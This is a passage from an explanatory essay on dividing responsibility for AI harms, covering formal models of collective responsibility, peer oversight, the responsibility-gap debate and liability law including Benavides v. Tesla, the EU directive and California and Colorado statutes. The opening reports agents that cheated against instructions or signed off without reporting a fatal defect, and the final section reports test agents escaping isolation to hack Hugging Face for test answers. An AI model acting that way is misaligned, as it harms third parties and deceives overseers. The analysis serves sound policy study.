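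Obedience is a much weaker defence for an agent that saw the program miss most of the patients and signed off on its own module without reporting the problem. It could have reported the problem without changing anybody else's work. The project manager had been told that missed cases were fatal, so it would have had good reason to want to know. An agent that keeps quiet in this situation has a defect that its developer should try to correct. The cheating agents in Vaid's experiments cannot use this defence, because their instructions forbade what they did and told them how to report the problem.

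Srinivasan and colleagues also tried requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager, but this did not reliably close the gap. One likely reason is that a coder who never runs the finished program has nothing to report. Testing the whole program was not part of any coder's module, so it is hard to accuse a particular coder of disobedience or neglect for not doing it. The mistake was in how the manager divided the work and in how the people who set up the team instructed the manager.

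## Outcomes for which no one, or everyone, is responsible

Any of the nine agents on a sepsis team could have tested the finished program, so all nine seem responsible for the patients it missed. Other groups produce bad results for which it is hard to hold any member responsible. Researchers study both problems with formal models in which an agent can be a person, a company or a program. Whether they find several responsible agents or none often depends on how they define responsibility.

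### When one member is responsible

Braham and van Hees (2018), in *Voids or Fragmentation*, take three conditions for responsibility from everyday morality. The person must be able to act intentionally and tell right from wrong. Their conduct must have helped cause the outcome, as judged by Wright's NESS test. They must also have had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it. A bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life does not meet the third condition, so she is not responsible for the robbery.

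Under this best-effort test, the alternative only has to improve the odds of avoiding the outcome. Many computer scientists use a stricter guarantee test, under which an agent is responsible only if at some point it could have prevented the outcome no matter what everyone else did.

*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) gives an example in which the two tests disagree completely. Three people vote by paper ballot on whether to spare a cat, and all three vote to kill it. None of them could have saved the cat alone, so nobody is responsible under the guarantee test. All three are responsible under the best-effort test, because each could have voted to spare it. Most people would surely agree with the best-effort test here.

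Responsibility also depends on knowledge. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025), Alice holds a short straw and a long one, and Bob draws the wrong one. He could have guaranteed a better result by drawing the other, but he did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore hold an agent responsible only if it also had a way to know what to do. The supplier in the clinic case could use this excuse if it had no way to find its labelling errors.

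### Responsibility as a fraction

Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure how much one agent's act mattered. The degree of responsibility of an act that helped cause an outcome is

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that act alone. If a candidate wins 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, every winning vote is already decisive and each voter's degree is 1.

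| Vote | Other votes that must change (k) | Each winning voter's degree | Sum of the degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 to 4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 11 to 0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.8 |
| 1,001 to 0 | 500 | 1/501 | 2.0 |

The degrees of responsibility do not add up to 1, so a court could not use them to divide a bill, as it could with Shapley shares. They also fall quickly when more people join in. Going from 6 votes to 7 halves everyone's degree. If a company's board voted to hide a safety defect, the directors in favour could halve their responsibility by persuading one more to support them, which nobody would accept as a defence.

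The fraction can also fail to reflect differences in power. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, imagines one voter with 1,000 votes, which he may split, and another with a single vote. If both support the winner, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because the first voter could make the single vote decisive with one change, splitting his votes equally. Halpern calls the definition naive and suggests that weights or a different formula may suit some uses better.

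Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions and the alternatives people had, though both matter for moral judgement. They accounted for knowledge in a separate measure, the degree of blame, which averages an agent's degree of responsibility over the situations it thought possible. Suppose ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, yet each has a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that what someone should have known may matter more in law than what they did know.

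An agent's degree of responsibility does not always shrink as the group grows. If a test by any one of the nine agents would have saved the sepsis patients, each agent has a degree of 1, and the same would be true with ninety agents.

### Overlapping responsibility and voids

*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes two factories on a river. The fish die only if both factories pollute. If both do, either could have saved the fish by not polluting, so both are responsible. The paper calls this diffusion of responsibility, but "overlapping responsibility" is a clearer name, because the paper's term refers to who could have prevented the harm, not how hard anyone tried.

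Their clemency example has the opposite problem. In many US states, a death row prisoner receives clemency only if the clemency board and the governor both support it. If both refuse and an innocent prisoner is executed, neither could have guaranteed his survival alone. The guarantee test therefore leaves a responsibility void, a bad outcome for which no member of the group is responsible.

| Case | What causes the harm | Guarantee test | Best-effort test | Degree of responsibility |
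|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both factories pollute | Both bad choices together | Both responsible | Both responsible | 1 each |
| Board and governor both refuse | Either bad choice alone | Neither responsible | Both responsible | 1/2 each |

The same rule can produce both an overlap, where several agents could each have stopped the harm, and a void, where none of them could. To launch an American Minuteman missile, the president must give the order and two officers must then turn keys at the same moment. If the missile is launched, each of the three could have prevented it. If it is not launched when the country needed to retaliate, none of them could have guaranteed the launch alone. The designers presumably chose this rule because it makes a launch easy to stop.

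The guarantee test seems too lenient in the clemency case. If the board and the governor decide at the same time and only the governor refuses, the governor is still not responsible under the test, because the board might have refused too. When the board goes first, as it does in practice, a governor who refuses after the board approves is responsible, but a board that refuses is not, because the governor might have refused later. Some philosophers would hold the board responsible for "seeing to" the execution, since its refusal removed the prisoner's last chance. That view is more convincing than excusing the board because of a decision the governor never made.

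### A panel that contradicts its members

In *The problem of no hands*, Duijf and Van De Putte (2021) discuss a panel that votes separately on three requirements for inviting a job candidate. The panel invites her if, for each requirement, a majority thinks she meets it.

| Member | Good researcher? | Good teacher? | Will do administrative duties? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
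| A | No | Yes | Yes | Do not invite |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | Do not invite |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | Do not invite |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Invite |

The panel invites a candidate whom all its members would reject. The philosopher Philip Pettit concludes that no member is responsible, because each gave an honest opinion. Braham and van Hees disagree, because any member could have blocked the invitation by voting no on all three questions, even though this meant misreporting two opinions. A company could likewise approve an AI model that all its reviewers consider too risky if they voted separately on accuracy, security and privacy.

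It seems harsh to blame people for failing to lie, but in a real meeting members could also object once they saw the result, or ask for a direct vote on the candidate. The void is therefore convincing only if the procedure gives them no chance to do either.

Duijf and Van De Putte found that some procedures produce voids even if members may vote dishonestly. In one example, three experts decide three questions by majority vote: whether a farm policy would create inequality, whether it would produce a food surplus, and whether the country needs a surplus. The government adopts the policy if the first answer is no and the last two answers match. Suppose all three experts say that the policy would create neither inequality nor a surplus, and that the country needs a surplus. The government then rejects the policy, which turns out to be a mistake.

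An expert who wanted to avoid rejection could have said there would be a surplus. That would have helped if the others disagreed about the surplus but thought the country needed one, and would have caused the rejection if they disagreed about the surplus but saw no need for one. Since the experts did not know how the others would vote, none of them had a clearly better vote. Duijf and Van De Putte prove that voids of this kind cannot occur if a yes on each question always counts in the same direction.

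### Why avoiding overlap requires a single decider

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, ask whether a group can share a decision without overlapping responsibility. They assume that agents act in turn and see every earlier move. Two agents can avoid overlap only if one of them controls the decision from the start. A larger group can choose who decides, but that agent must then be free to pick any outcome. Naumov and Tao call this an elected dictatorship.

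The proof starts with the agent who makes the last real choice. Whatever she picks, she could have picked something else, so she is responsible for the outcome. If an earlier agent could have ruled out that outcome, he is responsible too. For her to be the only one responsible, no one else can have had the power to rule out anything she might pick, so every option must be open to her. With only two agents, each can try to become the one who decides. A standard result in game theory shows that one of them can always succeed, so that agent had control from the start.

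Their American example shows how easily overlap appears. Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto. Under the Articles of Confederation there was no president to veto a bill, so only Congress was responsible. Concentrating power is therefore necessary to avoid overlap but not always sufficient. Under the Constitution, Congress could also have forced either result, yet it shared responsibility with the president.

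The theorem is a weaker argument for dictators than it first appears, because it rules out sharing responsibility for good outcomes as well as bad ones. The clemency process never produces overlapping responsibility for an execution, but it does for a reprieve, which either the board or the governor could have refused. Few people would object to the two sharing credit for a reprieve.

A secret ballot also avoids overlap without a dictator, but under the guarantee test it does so by creating a void, as in the vote on the cat. In their paper on responsibility gaps, Naumov and Tao prove that if everyone can see the earlier moves, a yes-or-no process has no voids exactly when it is an elected dictatorship. One example is a dean who can decide a matter or send it to a committee that votes by secret ballot. The dean is responsible whatever the committee decides, because he could have made the decision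 himself. People don't always judge this way. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, receivers took far fewer points from deciders who delegated an unfair choice.

### Changing the order

Jiang and Naumov's follow-up shows that a group can sometimes remove a responsibility void by making its members choose in turn. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a woman and a man in matching colours. Each has a red, a white and a blue costume. They choose separately, none of the colours match, and the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match alone, so there is a void.

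If they choose in the order Ann, Bob, Charles, both men can match Ann's colour, so the void becomes an overlap in which both are responsible for a failure. If the order is Bob, Charles, Ann, only Ann is responsible, because she can always match one of the men but neither man can guarantee that she will. Putting the indispensable person last works well here because she can see the earlier choices and still has time to act on them. A clinician who comes last in an AI supply chain often cannot see the earlier choices and has no time to act on them.

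Changing the order in which agents act does not help in the clemency case, where the void remains whoever goes first. It also cannot remove an overlap that exists when everyone acts at once, because each agent still has the action that would have prevented the harm. Jiang and Naumov also show that testing a complicated procedure for voids or overlap is computationally hard if it is given as a compact set of rules. A designer can check a small procedure by listing every possible sequence of choices, but the list can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

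### Overlap as a safeguard

Overlapping responsibility may make it harder to decide whom to blame, but it also means that more than one agent could have stopped the harm. Mohsen and Naumov therefore treat overlap as a design goal. They define peer k-oversight as an arrangement in which every harmful outcome has at least k agents responsible for it.

In one example, six factories surround three lakes. Each factory is next to two lakes and must dump one load of waste into one of them. Each lake is next to four factories, and its fish die only if all four dump there. One AI agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three. Either agent can keep all the fish alive by sending one load to each lake, because the other agent's factories can add at most two loads to any lake. If fish die, each agent could have prevented it. Even if one agent is faulty or malicious, the other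 can protect the fish.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some division of control achieves peer k-oversight, a division among just k agents can achieve it too. Adding more agents, such as extra reviewers, therefore doesn't raise the highest level of oversight that a procedure allows.

The guarantee covers only what agents can do, and they may not do it. All nine agents on the sepsis teams could have tested the program, but often none did. Overlap protects well against one agent failing for reasons unrelated to the others, but much less well if each agent does less because the others are there.

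### How common voids are

Braham and van Hees think responsibility voids, outcomes for which no one is responsible, are rare in committees. One kind requires a moral rule against strategic voting, as in Pettit's argument. The other requires members to believe, wrongly but with good reason, that their votes cannot make a difference.

Braham and van Hees think responsibility voids may be more common outside committees. For example, two friends might agree to meet but forget to say where. If one goes to Grand Central Station and the other to Café Central, neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option. Braham and van Hees cite the economist Samuel Bowles, who argues that a similar coordination failure among sharecroppers in India helps to keep people poor.

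Companies in an AI supply chain can usually contact the firms they deal with, so they seldom have the excuse that they could not coordinate. That excuse is more plausible for AI agents from different companies that meet in the middle of a task. Even then, the companies may be at fault for letting their agents act together without a way to coordinate.

Braham and van Hees also found a drawback to eliminating voids. Unless there is a dictator, people will sometimes be responsible for different features of the same outcome, which they call fragmentation. Suppose a hiring vote ends in a three-way tie between Ben and Alice, who work in the same field, and Charlie, who works in another. The chair breaks the tie for Ben. Someone who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the choice of field but not for the choice of a man, while someone who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the choice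 of a man but not for the choice of field.

Fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's responsibility, but Braham and van Hees conclude that it is better than voids or dictators. The clinic case suggests they are right, because holding the supplier responsible for the bad records and the clinic for the silent warning is more informative than holding both responsible for "the injury".

### Holding the group responsible

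If no member of the panel is responsible for inviting the candidate, perhaps the panel is. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group can be responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls what it does. A company with a board, records and a procedure for making decisions can meet these conditions even when no individual employee does. Pettit warned in 2007 that if society never holds groups responsible, "the door will open to abuses".

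Holding the group responsible gives it a reason to change its procedures. The panel might replace three separate votes with a single one. But a group cannot feel guilt or go to prison, and a fine may fall on shareholders or customers who had no part in the decision. Individuals may also hide behind the group, as Thompson feared. List and Pettit do not think group responsibility excuses the members, so it works best alongside individual responsibility.

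Their argument does not extend easily to a supply chain. In *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, Stephanie Collins distinguishes collectives that can act as agents from more diffuse ones. The supplier, the developer and the clinic are each organised enough to count as agents, but they have no procedure for making decisions together. Calling "the supply chain" responsible would therefore not give anyone in particular a reason to act.

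### Learning machines and the responsibility gap

Voids arise from how a group combines its members' choices, but a responsibility gap in AI may arise because a machine that cannot bear responsibility did part of the work. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, and that control requires predicting what it will do. A learning machine changes its behaviour through experience, so its manufacturer and operator may be unable to predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot fill.

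The weak point is the step from unpredictability to lack of control. A developer may be unable to predict which patient will receive a wrong dose and still know that its assistant will sometimes make mistakes. The developer can then test the assistant, limit the doses it may recommend, or decide not to sell it. Many current models keep the same parameters after release, so developers can test the version people will use, although not on every input. Skipping the test in the clinic case was ordinary carelessness, and the model's complexity does not excuse it.

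Matthias's argument is stronger if the supplier, the developer and the clinic all took reasonable care and the patient still received a wrong dose, because then nobody would be to blame. But nobody is to blame when a properly tested drug causes a rare reaction either, so learning machines may make blameless accidents more common without creating a new moral problem. The law can still require someone to pay for the harm.

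Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) considers an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime, such as killing soldiers who have surrendered. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned of the weapon's limits, or the commander if the weapon chose its own targets. He also argues that punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. He believes a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

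The argument depends on a machine being independent enough to free the commander from blame but not enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier. That comparison makes the gap look smaller, because people readily blame the adults who send children to fight, and recruiting young children is a war crime. A commander who uses a weapon knowing it may kill prisoners seems similarly responsible for taking that risk. Sparrow's conclusion that armies should not use such weapons could still be right if the risk is too high.

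Other critics question the responsibility gap more generally. Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so a case that doesn't fit one may still fit another. For example, a developer that could not have foreseen an error can still owe the patient an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks those who believe in gaps to specify when the gaps occur and why they would be so bad.

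*Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) suggests that when nobody is responsible for a harm, someone may be responsible for the fact that nobody is. If a conference fails to review a paper because its chair assigned no reviewer, the chair is at fault rather than any reviewer. A company that releases an AI system without arranging for anyone to monitor it could be responsible in the same way. This kind of responsibility requires that someone had the power to make the arrangement, and when AI agents recruit one another during a task, there may be no such person.

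In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List tentatively suggests that some AI systems might become responsible agents, as companies can. He would allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they could act as moral agents or if some arrangement transferred liability for what they did. The second option is safer, since it doesn't depend on whether a machine understands right and wrong.

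John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that it can be good to hand some tragic choices to a machine, even if that leaves nobody responsible. In these choices, such as which of two dying patients gets the last hospital bed, every option wrongs somebody, and a machine can relieve people of the unfair burden that deciding may place on them.

Relieving a doctor of guilt over an impossible choice is a benefit, but a hospital could get much of it from a published rule or a lottery, and the people who chose the rule could still be asked to defend it. The relief is also hard to limit to tragic choices. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, deciders escaped some of their punishment by letting a die choose, though they were only deciding whether to keep money for themselves. A hospital that had closed half its beds to save money could also escape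 some blame by letting a program choose between the two patients.

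## Legal rules that decide who pays

A court that awards damages must decide who pays them, even when people disagree about who is to blame. Assigning each party a share is enough only if the victim can find every party and every party can pay. Otherwise, the victim or the other wrongdoers must bear the unpaid amount.

### When one party cannot pay

Under several (or proportionate) liability, each defendant owes only its own share of the loss. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole loss from any one liable defendant, which can then claim the other defendants' shares from them.

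Suppose a court in the clinic case adopts the Shapley shares of $195,000 for the supplier, $375,000 for the developer and $330,000 for the clinic, but the developer has only $100,000 and is judgment-proof (unable to pay) for the rest. Under several liability, the patient collects $625,000 and loses the other $275,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient collects the full $900,000. If the supplier and the clinic cover the shortfall in proportion to their shares, the supplier pays about $297,000 in total and the clinic about $503,000.

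Many American states compromise by making a defendant jointly liable only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. The share must exceed 50% in Texas, while Illinois sets the threshold at 25% for losses other than medical bills. In the clinic case, the developer's share is about 42%, the clinic's 37% and the supplier's 22%. The table applies each rule to the whole loss, in thousands of dollars.

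| Rule | Supplier pays | Developer pays | Clinic pays | Patient collects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | 195 | 100 | 330 | 625 |
| Joint liability above 50% | 195 | 100 | 330 | 625 |
| Joint liability from 25% | 195 | 100 | 605 | 900 |
| Joint and several liability | 297 | 100 | 503 | 900 |

California divides the loss by type instead. Defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost wages, but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If pain and suffering made up 300 of the patient's 900, the developer's share of that part would be 125, which is the most the patient could lose.

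### Arguments for each rule

Several liability appeals to people who think that nobody should pay for what someone else did. It also makes a company's exposure easier to predict, because a small contributor's share does not depend on its partners' finances. The usual complaint against joint and several liability is that lawyers look for the richest defendant instead of the most careless one. In *Walt Disney World v. Wood* (1987), a woman was hurt when her fiancé rammed her car on a Disney ride. The jury put 85% of the fault on him, 14% on her and 1% on Disney, and under that rule Disney had to pay 86% of her damages.

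On the other hand, somebody must bear the loss when a wrongdoer is bankrupt, and the patient in the clinic case did nothing wrong. Joint and several liability is also less unfair to the supplier and the clinic than it may seem. Careful records would have reduced the harm by 450 and a working warning by 540, so neither company pays more than its own carelessness added. The 25% threshold charges the clinic 605, which is more than its carelessness added. A threshold can also make a small change in a jury's percentages very expensive. If the jury had put the clinic at 24%, the clinic would have paid only its own share.

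Supporters of joint liability add that companies choose their partners and can check whether those partners are insured. This is true of the clinic and the developer, which signed a contract, but much less true of the supplier, which may never have heard of the clinic. Joint liability might therefore discourage small suppliers from selling data for medical products, though some of them probably should be discouraged.

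Several liability creates another difficulty, which American lawyers call the empty chair. Each defendant has a reason to blame someone who is not in court, and the victim loses whatever share of the damages the jury assigns to that person. In a long AI supply chain, a deployer could blame a data seller that has dissolved or an agent whose owner nobody can identify. The victim would have to defend the absent party's conduct without access to its records.

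### Contribution claims and settlements

A defendant that has paid more than its share can bring a contribution claim against the others. If the patient sues only the clinic and collects 900, the clinic can recover 100 from the developer and 297 from the supplier, which leaves it paying 503. If the supplier is abroad and the clinic cannot collect from it, the clinic recovers only the developer's 100 and pays 800.

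Joint liability therefore leaves the clinic to find and sue the others, and to bear the loss if they are bankrupt. The clinic is usually better placed to find and sue them than an injured patient is, because its contract can require the developer to keep records and name its data suppliers. But a contribution claim still requires evidence of what the others did, and they have good reason to dispute it.

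Settlements can change the result again. Suppose the patient settles with the developer before trial for the developer's last 100. Some states subtract the settlement from the loss, so the supplier and the clinic still owe 800 between them. Others subtract the developer's share of the fault, so the supplier and the clinic owe only 525 and the patient collects 625 in total, the same as under several liability. In the second group of states, a patient has to be careful about settling for a small amount with anyone, even a company that is almost bankrupt.

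### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

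In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at $59 million for Benavides' parents and $70 million for Angulo, according to Expert Institute, a litigation services company. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most cases in 2006, so Tesla owed only 33% of those losses, or $42.57 million. Under the rule in the Disney case, Tesla could have owed the whole $129 million, less any credit for settlements. It would then have had to seek up to $86 million from McGee, which few drivers could pay. McGee had already settled separately with the Benavides family, Fortune (2025) reported.

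The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim. These applied to Tesla alone, so the division of fault determined less than a fifth of the $243 million it owed. Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million before the trial. It settled at least four other Autopilot cases afterwards, according to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historic $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026).

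The plaintiffs argued that the car was defective because it lacked a system to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. Business groups dispute this in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026). They argue that Florida law judges a 2019 car by 2019 technology, that the plaintiffs identified no 2019 car that would have prevented the crash, and that McGee overrode the safety features by pressing the accelerator. They also warn that broader automatic braking could make cars stop for hazards that do not exist.

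These objections are serious against the claim that the car needed more equipment, but weaker against the plaintiffs' other complaint, that Tesla exaggerated what Autopilot could do. A company that encourages drivers to rely on its product too much can share responsibility when they do, even if its rivals' cars had no better equipment. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues more narrowly that nothing Tesla did was bad enough to deserve punishment.

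Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to throw out the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the "net" compensatory damages. That limit would cut the punitive damages to about $128 million. The same limit applied to the full $129 million loss would leave the $200 million award intact, so the division of fault could reduce a punishment that the jury imposed on Tesla alone. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending.

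### When nobody can identify the product

Each of these rules assumes that the victim can show who contributed to the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the pellet was not his.

The same court faced a harder case in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumours on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had sold DES, and after so many years she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. The court invented market-share liability. If a victim sues companies that together sold a substantial part of the drug, each must pay a share of the loss equal to its share of the market, unless it proves it did not make the pills.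 In 1988 the court added that this liability is several, meaning that each company owes only its own share, so victims bear the shares of companies they cannot sue.

Suppose five companies sold dosing assistants built on the same faulty model, and the clinic kept no record of which one it had used. The patient lost 900 and sued three of the companies, which had 50%, 30% and 10% of the market. If each owed its market share of the loss, they would pay 450, 270 and 90, and the patient would collect 810. A company might pay for an injury that its assistant did not cause. But if all the assistants were equally dangerous, each company's payments over many injuries would roughly match the harm its own assistant caused.

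DES suited this rule because the manufacturers all used the same formula. AI products built on one model can differ in their instructions, safeguards and later training, so a careful company with half the market might pay for harm that its rivals mostly caused. In Napel and Welter's simulations of cartels, market shares often approximated responsibility poorly, which is another reason for caution. American courts have seldom extended the rule beyond DES. For AI, it would be cheaper to require the clinic to log which assistant it used.

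### The new European rules

The European Union has had common rules on liability for defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, as the European Commission's *Liability for defective products* explains. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

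A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can then try to prove otherwise. A court can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses to hand over relevant evidence. In the clinic case, these presumptions could spare the patient from tracing the wrong dose to particular training records.

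When several companies are liable under the directive, each is liable for the whole loss, and national law determines how they divide it among themselves. A third party's carelessness does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim. If the assistant was defective, the developer would therefore owe the patient all 900 and would have to claim against the clinic for its silent warning.

Only 100 is available from the developer, so the patient would need another defendant. The directive also makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable, and a component can be intangible. It is uncertain whether a batch of training records qualifies, because the directive's preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. The clinic is not a manufacturer, and switching off a warning that the developer let customers control probably would not make it one. The patient would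 have to sue the clinic under national law, and would usually have to prove negligence.

The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with that kind of claim. It would have given victims access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, let courts presume that a defendant's carelessness caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a campaign to simplify European law, so the victim of a careless deployer depends on national rules of proof.

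In October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to revive such rules. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Socialist and Green members wanted to, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the AI Act mostly sets obligations for companies and does not give an injured person a claim for damages, so it does not replace a liability law. At least one centre-right member, Axel Voss, also sees gaps in the law, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, who was interviewed in Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*.

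The Green member Kim van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. This would be a significant addition, because the Product Liability Directive applies only once a product reaches the market or someone puts it into service. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, but it does not compensate businesses for their losses. It would therefore not normally cover an AI system's attack on another company during a test.

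### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The clinic could not escape liability by arguing that the assistant chose the dose by itself. The law rules out the idea behind the responsibility gap, at least as a defence in court.

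The law is narrower than it sounds, because a defendant may still argue that its conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. A developer that cannot argue "the AI did it" may still make the similar argument that no reasonable company could have predicted what the AI did. To judge that argument, however, the court has to look at what the developer knew and tested. The law also leaves open how the supplier, the developer and the clinic should divide the loss.

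The lawyer Anita Srinivasan argues on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog that the law does not fit teams of agents from different companies. One company's agent might hand a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's, without any person choosing the combination. She objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the defence. The natural reading is that all three do, since each developed or used one of the agents. Her stronger objection is that unless the agents keep a record of what passed between them, the victim cannot show which one caused the harm, and a court has no basis for dividing the fault.

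She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, including which agent acted, what it received and produced, and who built it. Each agent would also need a standard identity that links it to its developer. To decide who pays, she suggests joint and several liability, shares by fault, or a presumption that the developer of the agent coordinating the others is mainly responsible.

Without logs, joint liability would be harsh on whichever company the victim sued, since that company could not prove a contribution claim against the others. Presuming that the coordinating agent's developer is responsible seems the better starting point, because that developer can refuse to let its agent work with agents that keep no records. But the developer should be able to shift the responsibility by proving that a customer chose the outside agents.

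### Colorado's rules for automated decisions

Colorado addresses the division of liability more directly, though only for discrimination. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated systems that influence important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, lend to them or rent them a home. It applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. Section 6-1-1707 sets out who is liable for claims under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws.

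The court must decide how much of the fault belongs to the developer and how much to the deployer. This section of the law creates no new joint and several liability, so a victim can collect the whole amount from one company only where existing law allows it. A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. Using an automated system is not a defence for either company, and California has a similar rule.

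The section also limits contracts that would undo the division. Suppose a bank uses a scoring program that unlawfully rejects older applicants, and a court finds the developer 70% at fault and the bank 30%. If their contract required the bank to reimburse the developer for all claims, the bank would normally end up paying the developer's 70% too. Colorado voids a clause that protects either company from damages for its own part in such discrimination. This rule addresses a problem Cobbe and colleagues found in AI service contracts, where providers keep control but disclaim legal responsibility.

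There is an exception if the deployer used the system in a way the developer did not intend and the developer met its duty to document the system. This gives developers a reason to define the intended uses narrowly. If a developer's salespeople promote the system for lending while its manual forbids that use, a court should count the salespeople's claims, because the law covers marketing as well as documentation.

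The companies can still buy insurance, which spreads the cost without moving it to the weaker party in the contract. The section would not help the patient in the clinic case, whose claim is for physical injury, not discrimination. It also does not cover the data supplier, unless the supplier counts as a developer of part of the system.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental AI agents when they escaped from an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test.

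California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes an attack by about 700 agents over roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that every major AI company faces the same problem and that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

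The case avoids most of the difficulties of dividing responsibility. OpenAI developed the agents, ran them and chose the test, so it could not easily blame a deployer or a user. The obvious remaining excuse is that the agents acted on their own, but the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the complaint's argument that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Proving this would matter even with AB 316 in force, because that law still lets a defendant argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

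The state alleges unfair business practices and public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court orders and the claim for profits are therefore probably a greater threat to OpenAI, unless the court counts violations differently, such as by the number of people misled.

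Even a complete victory for the state might not compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim. If poor security at Hugging Face also contributed, the owners of the five datasets might have claims against both companies, and a court would have to divide the fault between an attacker and its victim.

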